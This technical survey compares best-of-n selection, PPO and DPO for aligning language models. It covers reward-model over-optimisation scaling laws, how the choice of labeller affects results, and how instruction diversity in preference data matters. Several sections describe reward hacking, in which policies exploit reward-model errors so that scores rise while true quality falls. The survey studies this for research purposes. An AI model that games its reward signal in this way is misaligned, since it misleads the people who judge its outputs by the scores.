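Researchers long treated the KL formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible answers is finite, and that the same holds for the win rate formula. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large $n$ becomes. Similar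 limits apply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?", for which a chat model has very few likely answers. The formulas are nearly exact for long, open-ended answers, because the model almost never writes the same text twice.

Best-of-n also achieves nearly the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence. The policy with the highest win rate for a given divergence has a density proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$ for some constant $\lambda$. At the same divergence as best-of-2, that policy wins 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. At the same divergence as best-of-16, its advantage is about 0.01 percentage points. Beirami and colleagues reach the same conclusion from small worked examples. In theory, then, reinforcement learning can improve little on best-of-n at the same KL divergence, though it can reach much higher divergences than best-of-n can with any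 practical $n$.

### Paying per answer or paying once

Best-of-16 generates and scores 16 answers for every request. PPO needs a lot of compute once, for training, and then generates only one answer per request. Cui and colleagues' PPO run on UltraLM-13B, an open chat model built on the original LLaMA, generated 40,960 answers in 80 rounds of 512. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per request, so it reaches that number after about 2,700 requests. Training takes more compute per answer because it also updates the model, but even if it took ten times as much, PPO would use less compute overall after about 27,000 requests.

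A server can generate the 16 answers in parallel, so the user need not wait 16 times as long, but it still needs enough hardware to do so. Best-of-n is also less practical for open-weight models, because everyone who runs the model must run the reward model as well, whereas a trained policy is a single download. It is better suited to research, where it lets researchers test a reward model without training a policy.

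Beirami and colleagues also analyse a method that generates answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. If one answer in 16 passes, the method generates 16 answers on average, the same number as best-of-16. Its win rate is higher, at 96.9%, but so is its divergence from the original model, at 2.77 nats.

### Measuring over-optimisation

All these win rates depend on the assumption that the reward model is right. With a real one, over-optimisation eventually sets in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion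 parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. The team chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000 and then used it to correctly predict the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

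For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to $n$ of about 148. The gain in gold score is 0.90 at $n = 16$, 1.00 at the peak, 0.95 at $n = 1{,}024$ and 0.66 at $n = 60{,}000$. Most of the gain is reached by $n = 16$, and the decline after the peak is slow enough that a small evaluation could miss it.

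Larger reward models had lower values of $\beta$, so their scores remained useful for longer. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

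Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Best-of-n picks from answers the original model already writes, while each step of PPO starts from the result of the last, so the policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard the two methods optimise. When they plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO peaked slightly higher.

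The KL penalty in PPO stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. True quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. It falls only if the reward model errs in a consistent direction on unusual answers. For example, the model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping.

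Fresh labels can delay the decline. If the developer divides PPO training into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\ln k$, so each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. The team did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last.

The experiment had no labelling errors, because the gold model both supplied the labels and defined what counted as a good answer. With real AI feedback, the policy can also exploit the labeller's errors about what people want, and a judge that shares those errors would not detect the exploitation.

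### How far a given number of labels can go

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers and gives no information about any others. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean, which limits what any policy can learn from the labels. A separate argument limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for a policy with a KL divergence of $K$. Together they give

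$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. For best-of-16, the limit from the divergence alone is $1.92\sigma$, and a perfect reward model would achieve $1.77\sigma$.

To test the rule, the team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Arena. The team trained much smaller reward models on these labels and ran best-of-n on 128 other prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. The highest gold score for each number of labels $M$ closely followed a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model (1 is a perfect fit). A line in $M$ fitted badly, with an $R^2$ of 0.571. A line in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

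The pattern also held when the labels were noisy. In one version of the experiment, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's real preference, and $\sqrt{\ln M}$ still fitted well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 or 0.96.

Increasing the number of labels from 10,000 to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 12%. If AI labels cost a hundredth as much as human labels, a developer can buy a hundred times as many, but the benefit is far less than a hundredfold, and modestly better human labels could outweigh it.

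The rule also implies that the KL divergence should grow with $\ln M$. Since the divergence of best-of-n is roughly $\ln n - 1$, a developer with ten times as many labels can use an $n$ about ten times as large before the labels become the limit. Developers can't calculate the best $n$ from the formula, because $p$ is unknown in practice. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

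### When a larger n does harm

A rare mistake by the reward model is enough to ruin best-of-n at large $n$. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives the highest score to a kind of useless answer that the policy writes once in 1,000 samples. It is right on 99.8% of random pairs, but best-of-n selects a useless answer whenever at least one of the $n$ samples is useless, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

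| n | Chance of returning a useless answer | True win rate over a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 93% |
| 31 | 3.1% | 94% |
| 128 | 12% | 87% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 36% |

The true win rate peaks at about $n = 31$, while the reward model's scores keep rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking for such methods as the case where, beyond some threshold, true reward is lower than at the threshold even though the reward model's score and the KL divergence keep increasing.

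An AI labeller that agrees with people on almost every pair could therefore still pass on a blind spot that matters only after heavy selection. Human labellers can have blind spots too, and if theirs differ from the AI's, the better choice of labeller may depend on $n$.

Theorists disagree about how serious a flaw this is. Sriraman and Block (2026) report in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that Huang and colleagues had proved best-of-n is not the best way to use a reward model, and had proposed a version that penalizes answers the original model was unlikely to write. That proof measured success by the average true reward, and the reward model's error by the squared difference between its scores and the true ones. Yet in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ mostly did better or needed fewer samples.

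Sriraman and Block argue that the earlier proof used the wrong measures. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer it returns. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it misorders a random pair of answers. These measures are closer to how developers train and test these models. Under them, best-of-n with the right $n$ is optimal, and Huang and colleagues' version can be much worse.

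Sriraman and Block accept that too large an $n$ still causes reward hacking. They propose their own variant, which penalises a policy only when it makes an answer more likely than the original model does by more than a chosen factor. They prove that, with a suitable factor, the variant's performance does not decline as $n$ grows. Soft best-of-n is a gentler alternative. It picks one of the $n$ answers at random, favouring those with higher scores, so a single overrated answer doesn't always win. Each of these methods requires a developer to choose another setting instead of $n$, and choosing it well still requires some reliable judgements of true quality.

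DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted DPO-type methods well. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

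### Best-of-n and PPO on the same models

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and some human preference data, then used it for both best-of-n selection and PPO. On the first version of AlpacaEval, UltraLM-13B beat text-davinci-003 in 76.5% of comparisons when it generated one answer per request. Best-of-2 raised this to 84.6% and best-of-16 to 91.5%. The PPO version reached 86.3% with one answer per request.

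These figures overstate PPO's result relative to best-of-n, because the best-of-n runs used a sampling temperature of 1 and the PPO model used 0.7, which produces less random answers. The untrained model scored 80.7% on the leaderboard. If that is the right baseline for PPO, PPO gained 5.6 points, compared with 8.1 for best-of-2 and 15.0 for best-of-16. Win rates near 100% are harder to improve, so it is fairer to compare the logarithm of the odds of winning, which rose by 0.41 with PPO, 0.52 with best-of-2 and 1.20 with best-of-16.

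PPO helped least on the AlpacaEval benchmark. It raised the win rate from 39.9% to 57.8% on Evol-Instruct and from 38.2% to 64.9% on UltraChat. Cui and colleagues ran best-of-n only on AlpacaEval, so the comparison between PPO and best-of-n may not hold for other requests.

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues compared several methods on LLaMA 7B. The figures are again win rates against text-davinci-003.

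| Method | Human labels, human judges | Simulated labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | Not tested | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT only | 44.3% | 36.7% |

PPO scored 4.4 points higher than best-of-n here, a lead of about 1.8 standard errors. Two equally good systems would show a gap that large roughly 8% of the time. Best-of-16 also won about 51% of comparisons with human labels, so generating 64 times as many answers brought no improvement that the judges noticed. Over-optimisation can explain this, because the results would have kept improving with a perfect reward model.

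Both methods more than doubled the length of the average answer, from 278 characters after SFT to 570 with best-of-16 and 637 with PPO. These crowdworkers tended to choose the longer answer, so some of the gain from either method may come from length.

### The labeller can change which method looks better

Dubois and colleagues then repeated the comparison separately with labels from the crowdworkers, the noisy pool of simulated annotators and the single GPT-4 prompt. In each case, the judges came from the same source as the labels, except that the simulated judges had no added noise.

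Win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued with both crowdworkers and the simulated pool, but they did not fall with the single GPT-4 prompt. With that prompt, best-of-1,024 also appeared far better than PPO, the opposite of the result with crowdworkers. A developer who relied on that prompt alone would have chosen the wrong method and expected far more benefit from further optimisation than people would have seen.

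Dubois and colleagues think the difference arises because human labels vary, and inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. Their further tests support this explanation. Over-optimisation was strongest when the labels had both random flips and a mixture of annotators, and it also seemed to occur with random flips alone.

But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found clear over-optimisation with noiseless labels. They tested $n$ up to 60,000, and some of their reward models were far smaller than AlpacaFarm's, which had 7 billion parameters. The decline may start later with consistent labels and a larger reward model. In that case, the AlpacaFarm team would also have seen over-optimisation against GPT-4's preferences had they optimised further.

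This result has two possible explanations. Consistent AI labels may allow a developer to optimise harder, which would be a practical advantage over human labels. Or the policy may have been moving towards GPT-4's particular preferences, which a GPT-4 judge would count as improvement. The main human evaluation doesn't show which is correct, because it included a PPO model trained on the GPT-4 labels but no best-of-n results using those labels.

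The noisy simulated labels were worse for training but better for choosing a method. The simulated ranking of all the methods and reference models in the study had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A developer could therefore compare methods using deliberately noisy AI labels, then train the final model on consistent AI labels or human ones.

### Better reward models, similar policies

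Ivison and colleagues found that PPO produced slightly weaker models when the reward models were trained on a mixture of preference datasets than when they were trained on UltraFeedback alone. They also used the same four reward models to select the best of 16 answers from the SFT model.

| Reward model | Gain from best-of-16 | School mathematics after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
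| 13B, mixture | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The best reward model raised the average score by 4.5 points more than the weakest with best-of-16, but by only 0.6 points more with PPO, mostly from mathematics. These differences aren't directly comparable because the two averages cover different benchmarks, as best-of-16 makes sense only for tests with written answers. But the ranking also changed, with the 13B mixture better than 13B UltraFeedback for best-of-16 and worse for PPO.

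One likely reason is that best-of-16 requires the reward model to rank answers that the SFT model already writes, while PPO requires it to stay accurate as the policy moves away from those answers. The 70B UltraFeedback model also worked well with a weaker KL penalty than the 13B one, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

The choice of prompts also matters, and a strong reward model can improve a policy considerably if training covers the right kind of request. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on training questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and scored the answers with a 70B reward model, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. But the 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with mathematical prompts than with the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on.

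The point at which over-optimisation began depended on the test. With further PPO training, scores kept improving on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, but fell on GSM8K and on following precise instructions. Tracking AlpacaEval alone would therefore not have shown developers when to stop training.

The result of a best-of-n comparison between human and AI labels may not carry over to PPO. Comparing two reward models with best-of-n takes little compute, but it mainly measures how well they rank the current model's answers.

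### PPO and DPO

Ivison and colleagues also ran PPO and DPO on the same preference data, with no more than 60,908 pairs from each dataset:

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

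PPO scored higher every time, by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference. The size of the difference doesn't depend in any obvious way on whether people or models supplied the labels.

PPO's lead over DPO comes from particular skills. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The team suggests the coding and reasoning gains came partly from PPO models working through problems step by step more often. PPO's average safety score was 2.3 points higher, but all of that came from the Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, safety scores differed by less than a point.

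*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when reinforcement learning with a trained reward model should outperform DPO, and when DPO should do better. With unlimited data, and networks able to represent both the true reward and the ideal policy, the two methods give the same result. If only the policy network is too limited, reinforcement learning is at least as good as DPO, because it finds the best policy the network can represent. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO is at least as good, because it avoids the reward model's errors. If both are limited, either method can do better.

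Shi and colleagues expect a separate reward model to have an advantage over DPO when data is limited. The reward model only has to score finished answers, and the score may depend on a few features. DPO has to train the policy to represent how good the possible continuations are at every token, and their value depends on the SFT model as well as the reward. In a simplified problem with $D$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward, DPO's error after $N$ comparisons is at least proportional to $D/N$, while a reward model's error can fall to roughly $(k\ln D)/N$. With 1,000 features, 50 of which affect the reward, the reward model needs about a third as many labels as DPO, ignoring constants.

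That result covers only two-token answers and uses an estimator that would be impractical for a large network. Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did, particularly when data was scarce. The theory therefore gives some reason to train a reward model when labels are few and expensive, as human labels usually are, and to worry less about the choice when an AI labeller can supply plenty. In Ivison and colleagues' results, however, PPO's lead was largest on the smallest dataset and on one of the AI-labelled ones, so the number of labels is not the only influence.

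### Training a model on its own best answers

A developer can train the policy to imitate the results of best-of-n, which avoids the extra computation of sampling n answers at inference. The simplest method is expert iteration, which runs best-of-n on a set of new instructions and then fine-tunes the SFT model on the selected answers. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n answers in a similar way.

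In AlpacaFarm, one round of expert iteration preserved only part of the benefit of best-of-n selection. With human labels and judges, best-of-1,024 beat the SFT model by 6.4 points and expert iteration beat it by 1.4. In simulation, the gains were 8.3 and 5.2 points. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model only on the winning answer, so the data doesn't show why the other 1,023 lost. PPO, which uses the reward model's scores for both good and bad answers, did better than expert iteration in both settings.

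More recent methods, such as Google DeepMind's BOND, aim to match the whole best-of-n distribution instead of copying individual winners. The density $nu^{n-1}$ shows what such a policy should look like. It makes each answer $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as the SFT model does, where $u$ is the share of answers that score lower. With $n = 16$, an answer better than 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely, and a middling answer almost disappears. Since

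$$nu^{n-1} \propto e^{(n-1)\ln u},$$

this is also the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with a reward of $\ln u$ and a KL weight of $1/(n-1)$, or about 0.067 for $n = 16$. Best-of-n is thus a special case of the KL-penalised objective in which an answer's rank replaces its raw score.

Using ranks limits the effect of extreme rewards. A reward model may give one strange answer a score of 50 when good answers get 3, and ordinary reinforcement learning would train the policy towards that answer. With ranks, the strange answer counts for hardly more than any other answer near the top. But the ranking still comes from the reward model, so a policy that copies best-of-1,024 perfectly also copies whatever over-optimisation occurs at that $n$.

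## Data experiments on the diversity of instructions

PPO, DPO and best-of-n selection all need a set of instructions, and what a model learns depends partly on the requests in that set. Cui and colleagues designed UltraFeedback on the principle that preference data should be both large and diverse. If they are right, some of the gains attributed to AI labels may come from more diverse instructions, since cheaper labels let a developer cover more kinds of request.

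### Four kinds of variety

A preference dataset can vary in the number of distinct instructions, the range of topics and tasks, the difficulty of the requests, and the answers to each instruction. It can be diverse in one of these ways but not in another. For example, a set of 60,000 different arithmetic questions with one pair of answers each covers only one kind of task, while a set of 10,000 instructions on everything from cooking to contract law, with six pairs of answers each, has the same number of pairs and a much wider range.

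Where a developer uses the instructions also matters. DPO and reward-model training need a labelled pair of responses for each instruction, while PPO can use unlabelled instructions. Extra variety could therefore help the reward model but not the policy, or the reverse.

### Measuring variety with tags

In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag each instruction in a collection of open SFT datasets with the user's intentions, without giving it a fixed list. It produced more than 100,000 different tags. The team dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times and merged those with almost the same meaning, such as "information request" and "request for information", which left 6,587.

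If $T_i$ is the set of tags on instruction $i$, $T$ is the set of all tags and $n$ is the number of instructions, then

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{|T_1 \cup \dots \cup T_n|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{complexity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|T_i|.$$

Suppose the only tags are cooking, translation, Python, debugging and poetry. A dataset of two instructions, one tagged "Python" and "debugging" and the other tagged "poetry", covers three of the five tags, so its diversity is 60%. Its complexity is 1.5, the average number of tags per instruction.

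The team then fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different sets of 6,000 examples and tested them on MT-Bench. With complexity fixed at about 5 tags per instruction, scores rose as the examples covered more of the tags, but hardly changed between 50% and 90% coverage. A random sample covered 71.9%, so a developer who samples at random from a broad pool may get most of the benefit of coverage. With coverage fixed at 100%, scores also tended to rise with complexity.

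The model trained on the most complex set scored 6.44, practically the same as Vicuna's 6.39. Vicuna, an open model, was trained on about 125,000 examples, about 20 times as many.

These experiments used SFT, so they don't show how much variety matters in preference data. The measure is also rough, because it treats "C++ programming" and "software development" as being as distinct as two unrelated topics, and it depends on how fine the tags are. Ivison and colleagues sorted instructions into only 14 categories, such as coding, summarisation and creative writing, and almost any general chat dataset would cover most of them.

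### UltraFeedback's six sources

Cui and colleagues chose 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, each meant to develop particular abilities. Ivison and colleagues later trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on the preference pairs from each source separately. The table combines data from both studies.

| Source | Instructions | Intended ability | Pairs | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Truthfulness, honesty | 811 | 56.7 |
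| FalseQA | Questions with a false premise | Truthfulness | 2,339 | 57.8 |
| Evol-Instruct | Requests that a model made more complex | Instruction following, helpfulness | 10,000 | 58.1 |
| UltraChat | Model-generated conversations | Instruction following, helpfulness | 9,929 | 58.6 |
| ShareGPT | Users' conversations with ChatGPT | Instruction following, helpfulness | 19,948 | 57.9 |
| FLAN | Many standard language tasks | Helpfulness, honesty | 20,939 | 58.9 |
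| Full dataset | – | – | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 56.8 |

Cui and colleagues took ten instructions per task from three of FLAN's four parts, so that no large task would dominate. They used TruthfulQA and FLAN for honesty because both come with reference answers, which helped GPT-4 judge whether an answer's confidence was justified.

Cui and colleagues credit diversity for some of UltraFeedback's success, but all their training runs, including those in the appendices, use the full range of instructions. Their main evidence is indirect. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices 66.8% of the time across four test sets, compared with 60.1% for Ziya, the best earlier open reward model with results on all four. But their model was also larger, with 13 billion parameters to Ziya's 7 billion, and the training data differed in much more than variety.

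Ivison and colleagues' results by source come closer to testing the effect of instruction diversity. Each source except TruthfulQA gave the best result in at least one category, such as safety for FalseQA and instruction following for ShareGPT. The truthfulness score was measured on TruthfulQA, yet training on TruthfulQA's own questions lowered it slightly, perhaps because 811 pairs were too few. Training on the full dataset gave a truthfulness score of 69.3, compared with 62.4 for the best single source, FLAN.

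This suggests that the sources complement one another, but the full dataset is also three times as large as the largest source. Sets of about 10,000 pairs allow a fairer comparison. At that size, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat scored 58.1 and 58.6 on their own, while the three sets that Ivison and colleagues drew from all of UltraFeedback scored between 57.3 and 58.1, so mixing the sources brought no visible benefit. Even allowing for the mixed sets' narrower choice of answer models, quantity could plausibly explain most of the full dataset's lead.

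### More instructions or more answers to each

The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) tests the effect of adding instructions separately from the effect of adding pairs of answers. The team started with one pair for each of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 instructions, then formed more pairs from the same four answers to each instruction, which increased the dataset to 180,000 and then 383,000 pairs. On average, the model trained on 383,000 pairs did about as well as the one trained on 64,000, though its scores on school mathematics and AlpacaEval were slightly lower. When the team instead added pairs with new instructions, several scores improved noticeably.

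A simple statistical model shows why new instructions should help more. Suppose the error in what a model learns has one part that varies between instructions, with variance $\tau^2$, and another that varies between pairs for the same instruction, with variance $\sigma^2$. With $m$ instructions and $k$ independent pairs for each, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk}.$$

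If the two variances are equal, collecting six pairs per instruction instead of one reduces the total variance by 42%, while collecting one pair for each of six times as many instructions reduces it by 83%. The actual reduction from six pairs per instruction is less than 42%, because pairs made from the same four answers overlap.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the same pattern for reward models in mathematics. They had 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each, labelled as correct or incorrect. An eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each gives as many examples as all of them with five each. Among sets of equal size, those with more questions consistently produced better reward models, especially when the model had to choose among 64 answers instead of 4. The labels recorded correctness, so the result may not carry over fully to preferences.

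However, new instructions are not always better than those already used in SFT. The Tülu 3 team compared 100,000 instructions used in SFT with unused instructions from the same sources, and the unused ones gave slightly better results after DPO. But with instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using only those from SFT worked better than combining them with unused ones.

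Targeted instructions had mixed results too. The team generated new ones for precise instruction following, mathematics and coding. The instruction-following set improved the skill it targeted, but the mathematics and coding sets did not, and they slightly lowered the average score. Across 14 mixtures of sources, the average ranged only from 60.5 to 62.3, so once a dataset is broad, the exact mixture may matter less than one would expect from the effort spent tuning it.

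### New instructions for PPO

A developer can choose PPO's instructions to match a task. Ivison and colleagues tested three sets of instructions: GSM8K's training questions, mathematical requests from several datasets, and a random sample from UltraFeedback. Training on the GSM8K questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62%. The broader mathematical requests were less useful, even with some of the stronger reward models.

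The team then tried to improve the model's general performance. It added 20,000 math and 20,000 coding instructions to those in UltraFeedback and drew 60,908 at random from the combined set to keep the amount of training the same. The table shows the average over all benchmarks.

| Reward model | UltraFeedback instructions | With added mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 |
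| 13B, mixture of datasets | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture of datasets | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The average fell in all four cases, and mathematics and coding didn't consistently improve. Training on all the instructions, without cutting the total back to 60,908, brought no further gain. Ivison and colleagues think that UltraFeedback was already diverse enough and that the change took training away from other tasks.

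On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6 and coding from 55.0 to 48.2, although the added instructions were meant to help with these skills.

One explanation is that the reward models generalise poorly. UltraFeedback contains relatively few answers to difficult mathematical or coding requests. If a reward model trained on it overrates a certain kind of wrong answer to such requests, PPO will make that kind more common. This fits the finding that the smallest UltraFeedback reward model did worse with any instructions other than UltraFeedback's. It doesn't explain why the Tülu 2 model lost only 0.4 points with a 70B UltraFeedback reward model while the Llama 3 model lost 6.9. The Llama 3 figure is a single result, and PPO runs sometimes collapse for other reasons.

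Researchers at ByteDance had the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million instructions to their original 1 million and saw no improvement. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and it rated the policy's answer higher for about 90% of the new instructions. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and scored higher only because the policy had exploited the reward model. The reward model was trained on human preferences, so AI labels did not cause the problem.

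They then kept only the 10% of new instructions with the lowest scores, reasoning that these were harder and gave the policy less chance to exploit the reward model. This selection, together with a schedule that began with coding and mathematics, improved the result by 1.1 points on one of their test sets. The selected tenth therefore helped more than the full set of new instructions, although the schedule may account for some of the improvement.

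Hou and colleagues also saw little benefit from using many instructions in PPO. They had more than 200,000 available, but their policy improved quickly at the start of training and then barely at all, while its reward kept rising. They recommend collecting as many varied instructions as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

### Small selected sets against large ones

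If many instructions add little, a developer may do better by choosing a few carefully. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, changed the labelling method, the instructions and the answer pairs one at a time, using DPO on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. To select instructions, they collected five answers to each one from different models and had Llama 3.1 70B score the answers from 0 to 9. They kept the instructions whose scores varied little, using a variance limit of 1.5. For example, scores of 8, 8, 7, 9 and 8 have a variance of 0.4, while scores of 9, 8, 3, 7 and 2 have a variance of about 7.8.

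The low-variance instructions gave better results than the others, including a gain of 4.6 points on Arena-Hard. He and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from small differences between good answers than from obvious errors. The low-variance instructions also scored an average of 2.2 points higher than instructions that two models had rated highly for quality. He and colleagues call this alternative InsTag, but it used a quality rating rather than the tag coverage that Lu and colleagues had measured, so the result doesn't show whether coverage matters.

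With the number of pairs fixed at 14,000, the improvements together raised the average from 40.4 to 45.7. Better answer pairs contributed 2.5 points, scoring answers singly instead of in pairs contributed 1.8, and choosing low-variance instructions contributed 1.1. The choice of instructions was the last change and might have contributed more had it come first, but here it mattered less than how the same AI labeller scored the answers.

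*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends almost the opposite selection, keeping the instructions for which a reward model's predicted preferences vary most between pairs of answers. DPO on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 21.3% to 30.3% on Arena-Hard and beat training on the full dataset. The paper describes the labels as human, although UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4.

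The two studies measure variance differently, which may explain some of the conflict, but one still favours instructions whose answers are hard to separate and the other favours instructions on which preferences vary widely. He and colleagues kept the number of pairs the same, so only the study of preference variance compared its selected set with a larger one. The results show that selection can matter, but they don't support a general rule about which instructions to select. Either method could also narrow the range of topics, so developers who use one should check that whole categories haven't disappeared.

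Selection seems to matter at very large scales as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved its reward models, while adding filtered pairs improved them steadily. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, and an automatic process that built on their work filtered tens of millions more. The unfiltered pairs presumably covered a huge range of requests, so variety did not make up for unreliable labels.

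A developer can also save money by choosing which answers to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects the most informative pair of answers to label for each instruction, and reports gains across different sources of instructions. The method first needs answers from many models, so generating them may become the main expense when labels are very cheap.

### Does variety explain the advantage of AI labels?

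Price is the clearest link between AI labels and instruction diversity. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) estimates that a GPT-4o preference label costs about $0.0011 for school mathematics problems, and cites $0.67 for a human label.

At those prices, 1,000 dollars would buy about 1,500 human labels or about 900,000 AI labels, though fewer AI labels if the answers were longer than those to school mathematics problems. Instructions in Lu and colleagues' pool have 4.5 tags on average, so 1,500 of them would have about 6,700 tags in total. They could cover the pool's 6,398 different tags only if almost no tag appeared twice.

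More varied instructions also raise the price of human labels more than the price of AI labels. NVIDIA needed specialists to label much of HelpSteer3-Preference, while a developer can send every kind of request to the same model. But the model may judge some kinds badly, as GPT-4 did with reasoning tasks in UltraFeedback's agreement study.

Some training results fit the idea that the instructions matter more than the labeller. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, datasets with the same kind of labeller differed by several points, whereas the human and GPT-4 labels from AlpacaFarm differed by only 0.7 points. In *Tulu 3*, five AI labellers judged answers to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback instructions, and the average scores of the resulting models ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

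In another experiment, however, the Tülu 3 team kept the instructions from existing datasets, including NVIDIA's human-labelled HelpSteer2, and replaced both the answers and the labels, using GPT-4o as the labeller. Models trained on the new versions were better than those trained on the originals. The instructions were the same, so their variety can't explain the improvement. Better answers could explain it, since the new ones came from newer models and partly from the model being trained.

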